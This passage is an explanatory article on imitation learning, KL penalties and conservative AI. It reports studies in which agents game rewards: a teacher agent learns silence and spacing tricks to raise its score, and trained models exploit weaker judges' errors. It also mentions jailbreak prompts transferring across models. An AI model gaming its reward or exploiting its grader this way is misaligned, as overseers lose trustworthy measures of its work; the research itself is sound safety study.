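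*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same difficulty in imitation learning, which can fail when the expert has information that the imitator lacks. Its method infers what the expert was trying to achieve and lets the agent explore to make up for the missing information. This requires a prior on how bad it is to explore in ways the expert didn't demonstrate. Acceptable examples don't supply that information about possible violations.

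Adding a sensor isn't always enough, as with the burritos that look identical in a photograph. On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of the images, as the AI models them. The AI can't see whether a burrito contains toxin, but it may know that its examples came from shop ingredients and ordinary cooking. A cautious AI would make the next burrito the same way rather than build machinery to assemble one from scratch. This protects only against differences that the AI's model of causes includes. If the model leaves out how an ingredient was stored, the AI could use a badly stored one without detecting any difference from its examples.

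### The radioactive burrito

Including too many features, by contrast, makes the robot refuse too many trips. If its records include the date, every trip tomorrow lies outside the closure, and the robot refuses them all. This reduces only coverage, but it may give the designers or the system a reason to look for a way around the refusals.

Stuart Armstrong's *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) describes how that can go wrong. Taylor's system samples from the natural distribution of burritos, restricted to those it can make. Suppose a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14 in all food. Every example burrito is slightly radioactive, and the system learns this as a feature of burritos. By the time it starts cooking, the extra radiation has faded. Every burrito it can make now has zero probability under the learned distribution, so ordinary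 cooking counts as infinitely unnatural.

The designers might respond by giving the system more options. Suppose some of the example burritos contained bits of tin foil, so the system has learned that the amount of metal can vary. It could then fill a burrito with tiny machines that filter out carbon-12 atoms, which restores the expected proportion of carbon-14. This burrito fits the learned distribution better than a normal one.

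Taylor objected that a burrito full of nanomachines would itself be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but replied that such burritos were "not ruled out" while all normal ones were, and conceded that a better example might exist. Both points hold in a numerical example. Suppose the learned distribution gives ordinary burritos a total probability of 2^−40 and those with nanomachines 2^−30. A system that samples from whatever it can make will choose the ones with nanomachines about 1,000 times as often. But 30 bits is still very unnatural, and a system with an allowance of 3 bits would make neither kind. The irrelevant feature therefore lowers coverage if the limit is absolute, and causes false permissions if the system picks the least unnatural option available.

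### When the situation changes

If the situations that arise change but what is acceptable stays the same, a closure learner loses only coverage. This happens, for example, when the studio spends a month clearing out drafts.

A shift in the mix of situations is more dangerous for learners whose guarantee limits the average rate of violations, such as the weight-doubling learner that chooses acts from demonstrations. Suppose such a learner commits violations in 1% of cases, all of them at night, and nights made up 2% of its training. If it is then used only at night, its violation rate is 50%. Designers can bound the increase if they know how far the mix may shift. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common, the violation rate can rise at most tenfold.

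When the limits on acceptable behavior tighten, every learner that relies on old examples gives false permissions. Suppose the hospital moves beds into a corridor, and the safe limit there falls to 0.8 m/s. The robot still permits itself up to 1.1 m/s, so 43% of its range of speeds is now unacceptable. New examples don't reveal this, because the staff's slower trips also fit the old rule. If the limit had risen instead, the robot would only have been slower than necessary until it saw faster trips.

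The robot could discard old examples and use only the last 100 trips. If these are spread evenly over the acceptable box, it keeps 96% coverage on average with two features. But it may go on driving too fast until the staff have made 100 new trips, because the guarantee returns only when every remaining example dates from after the change. The robot can't detect that point from the examples alone, so someone has to tell it when the rules change.

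Arbital lists "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well in one context and badly once new options open up, among the problems that conservatism might help with. A sufficiently conservative AI might keep using options similar to approved ones. This protects against new options, but not against old ones that have become harmful. The agent's own actions can make an old option harmful. For example, if it deletes one of two copies of a finished edit, deleting the other becomes unacceptable.

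### Staying close to a learned imitation

When developers penalize a language model for moving away from its original behavior, which imitates human text, they usually measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/b(y)),

where π is the new policy and b the imitation. Taylor's limit on unnaturalness restricts the largest ratio between two such distributions, whereas KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. An agent that always does something the imitator does with probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p), measured in nats. One chance in 1,000 corresponds to 6.9 nats, and one in a billion to 20.7.

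A limit on KL divergence rules out anything the imitator would never do, because doing it would make the divergence infinite. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every possible next token some probability, even if the probability of a whole sequence is extremely small. A limit therefore restricts most bad behavior but doesn't make it impossible.

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen et al. explain why the penalty for departing from the imitator may be too small. Suppose the technician never deletes finished edits, but the imitator, having limited data, assigns deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator still predicts the technician very well, with an error of only 0.001 nats. An agent that always deletes finished edits is 6.9 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the technician. Training the imitator to predict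 a person well therefore doesn't ensure that a policy close to the imitator is also close to the person.

More data would help with finished edits, since the imitator would see the technician leave them alone. The main theorem concerns situations that have never come up. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly like this:

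1. Take any model of the technician that fits the records, and any event that has never happened but is easy to describe, such as the disk holding exactly a million files.
2. Construct a twin that agrees with this model until the event happens, and from then on follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The twin's program is longer only by the descriptions of the event and the reward, instructions for finding such a plan, and a number that specifies how good the plan must be. If these take Δ extra bits, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
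4. Until the event, both models predict the same acts, so no data can change their relative weight. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of about 2^−Δ or more. The agent can switch to the plan permanently at a one-time cost of about Δ bits.

If Δ is 30, the penalty is about 21 nats, however long the agent then follows the plan. A pessimistic agent becomes careful because it can't rule out a model in which an unprecedented event is disastrous, but here a reward-seeking agent can use the same kind of model to justify following the plan.

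More training data rule out the simplest events, since these will already have happened, but this helps very slowly. Cohen et al. prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Because rewards are imperfect, Cohen et al. assume that near-maximal reward is harmful; the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no computer can run, and it assumes that the agent can find the plan. Under these assumptions, the failure causes false permissions, which can be as bad as the reward allows. Other measures of distance may be worse. Cohen et al. prove that if the limit is on total variation, which adds up the differences in probability, the agent raises the probability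 only of reward-maximizing acts, even when the imitation is perfect.

### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen et al. tested part of this argument in 2024 with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher whose reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also served as the imitator. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

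With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave this a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that silence was the obvious continuation and used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so more reward. With 10 nats, it managed this only partly.

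Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the teachers' behavior:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model or 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model or 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent reliably do what the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen et al. doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the agent was probably farther from real people than from the imitator. When conversations were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. Developers should therefore look at the total divergence, since a limit of 0.01 nats per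 token still allows 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little KL divergence. It doesn't show that the highest-reward plans are simple in general, as Cohen et al. acknowledge. They used three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because that agent had learned too little. The behavior they observed, a teacher staying silent, is also far less serious than a catastrophe.

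Later results are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from a judge based on Qwen3-14B, both without a KL penalty and with penalties of several strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed that the trained model exploited the weaker judge's errors similarly in every case.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves a more reassuring result for graders that only accept or reject. In the policy that best balances score against KL penalty, the share of flawed answers among the accepted ones is the same as in the original model. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of the original model's answers, and 5% of those are flawed. Flawed accepted answers rise from 1% of all output to at most 5%, however weak the penalty. The result depends on the grader giving flawed and sound accepted answers equal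 scores. The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to b(y)e^(r(y)/β), where b(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is its score, and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the flawed answers score half a point higher, they become 148 times as common relative to the sound ones, and their share of the two groups combined rises from 5% to 89%.

Rare but enormous scoring errors can defeat the penalty. Suppose an agent takes an act once in 1,000 times that the imitator would take once in a billion. This adds only about 0.013 nats to the penalty, but if the grader mistakenly scores the act at a million, the average score rises by 1,000. Research summarized by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, shows that with such "heavy-tailed" errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.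 The researchers also measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with the milder, light-tailed kind.

Cohen et al. wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized. But *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows recent work that trains models on automatically checkable tasks without a KL penalty, so those models lack even this imperfect limit.

The problem comes from optimizing against the imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), two of the same researchers examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival, and explain why they think each fails.

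### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen et al. propose to keep the KL limit but replace the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one described earlier, which asks for help when its models of the person disagree. Suppose two equally likely models put the probability that the technician deletes a draft at 30% and zero. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to 15%, so an agent can delete drafts every time with a KL divergence of only 1.9 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower value, zero, so no finite KL limit would allow the agent to delete drafts.

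They summarize the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, it assigns every act at least as high a probability as the pessimistic imitator does. Any policy within the budget is then at least as close to the real person as to the imitator, so the limit works as intended.

In an unfamiliar situation, the plausible models may have no act in common, so the agent must stop or ask. Cohen et al. expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best performance an AI could achieve. Nobody has found a practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen et al. are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

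*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that uses a group of models and is practical to run. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and compares the probabilities that all the models give it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all the values, where s is the number of models the designers believe are safe. After R failed attempts, it abstains. For any set of unsafe answers, even one nobody has defined, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

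With two models, s = 1, and R = 1, this is the pessimistic imitator's rule. For the two models of the technician in the previous section, it abstains 30% of the time. Raising R to 5 reduces that to 0.2% but makes the guarantee five times weaker.

The method needs models that often give similar probabilities to the same answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. If the overlap is 1%, the method still abstains 37% of the time after 100 attempts, and by then the limit on its risk is 100 times the safe models' risk. It also fails if the models share a flaw. A backdoor in one model would probably be absent from the others, but some prompts that get around safety training work on many models.
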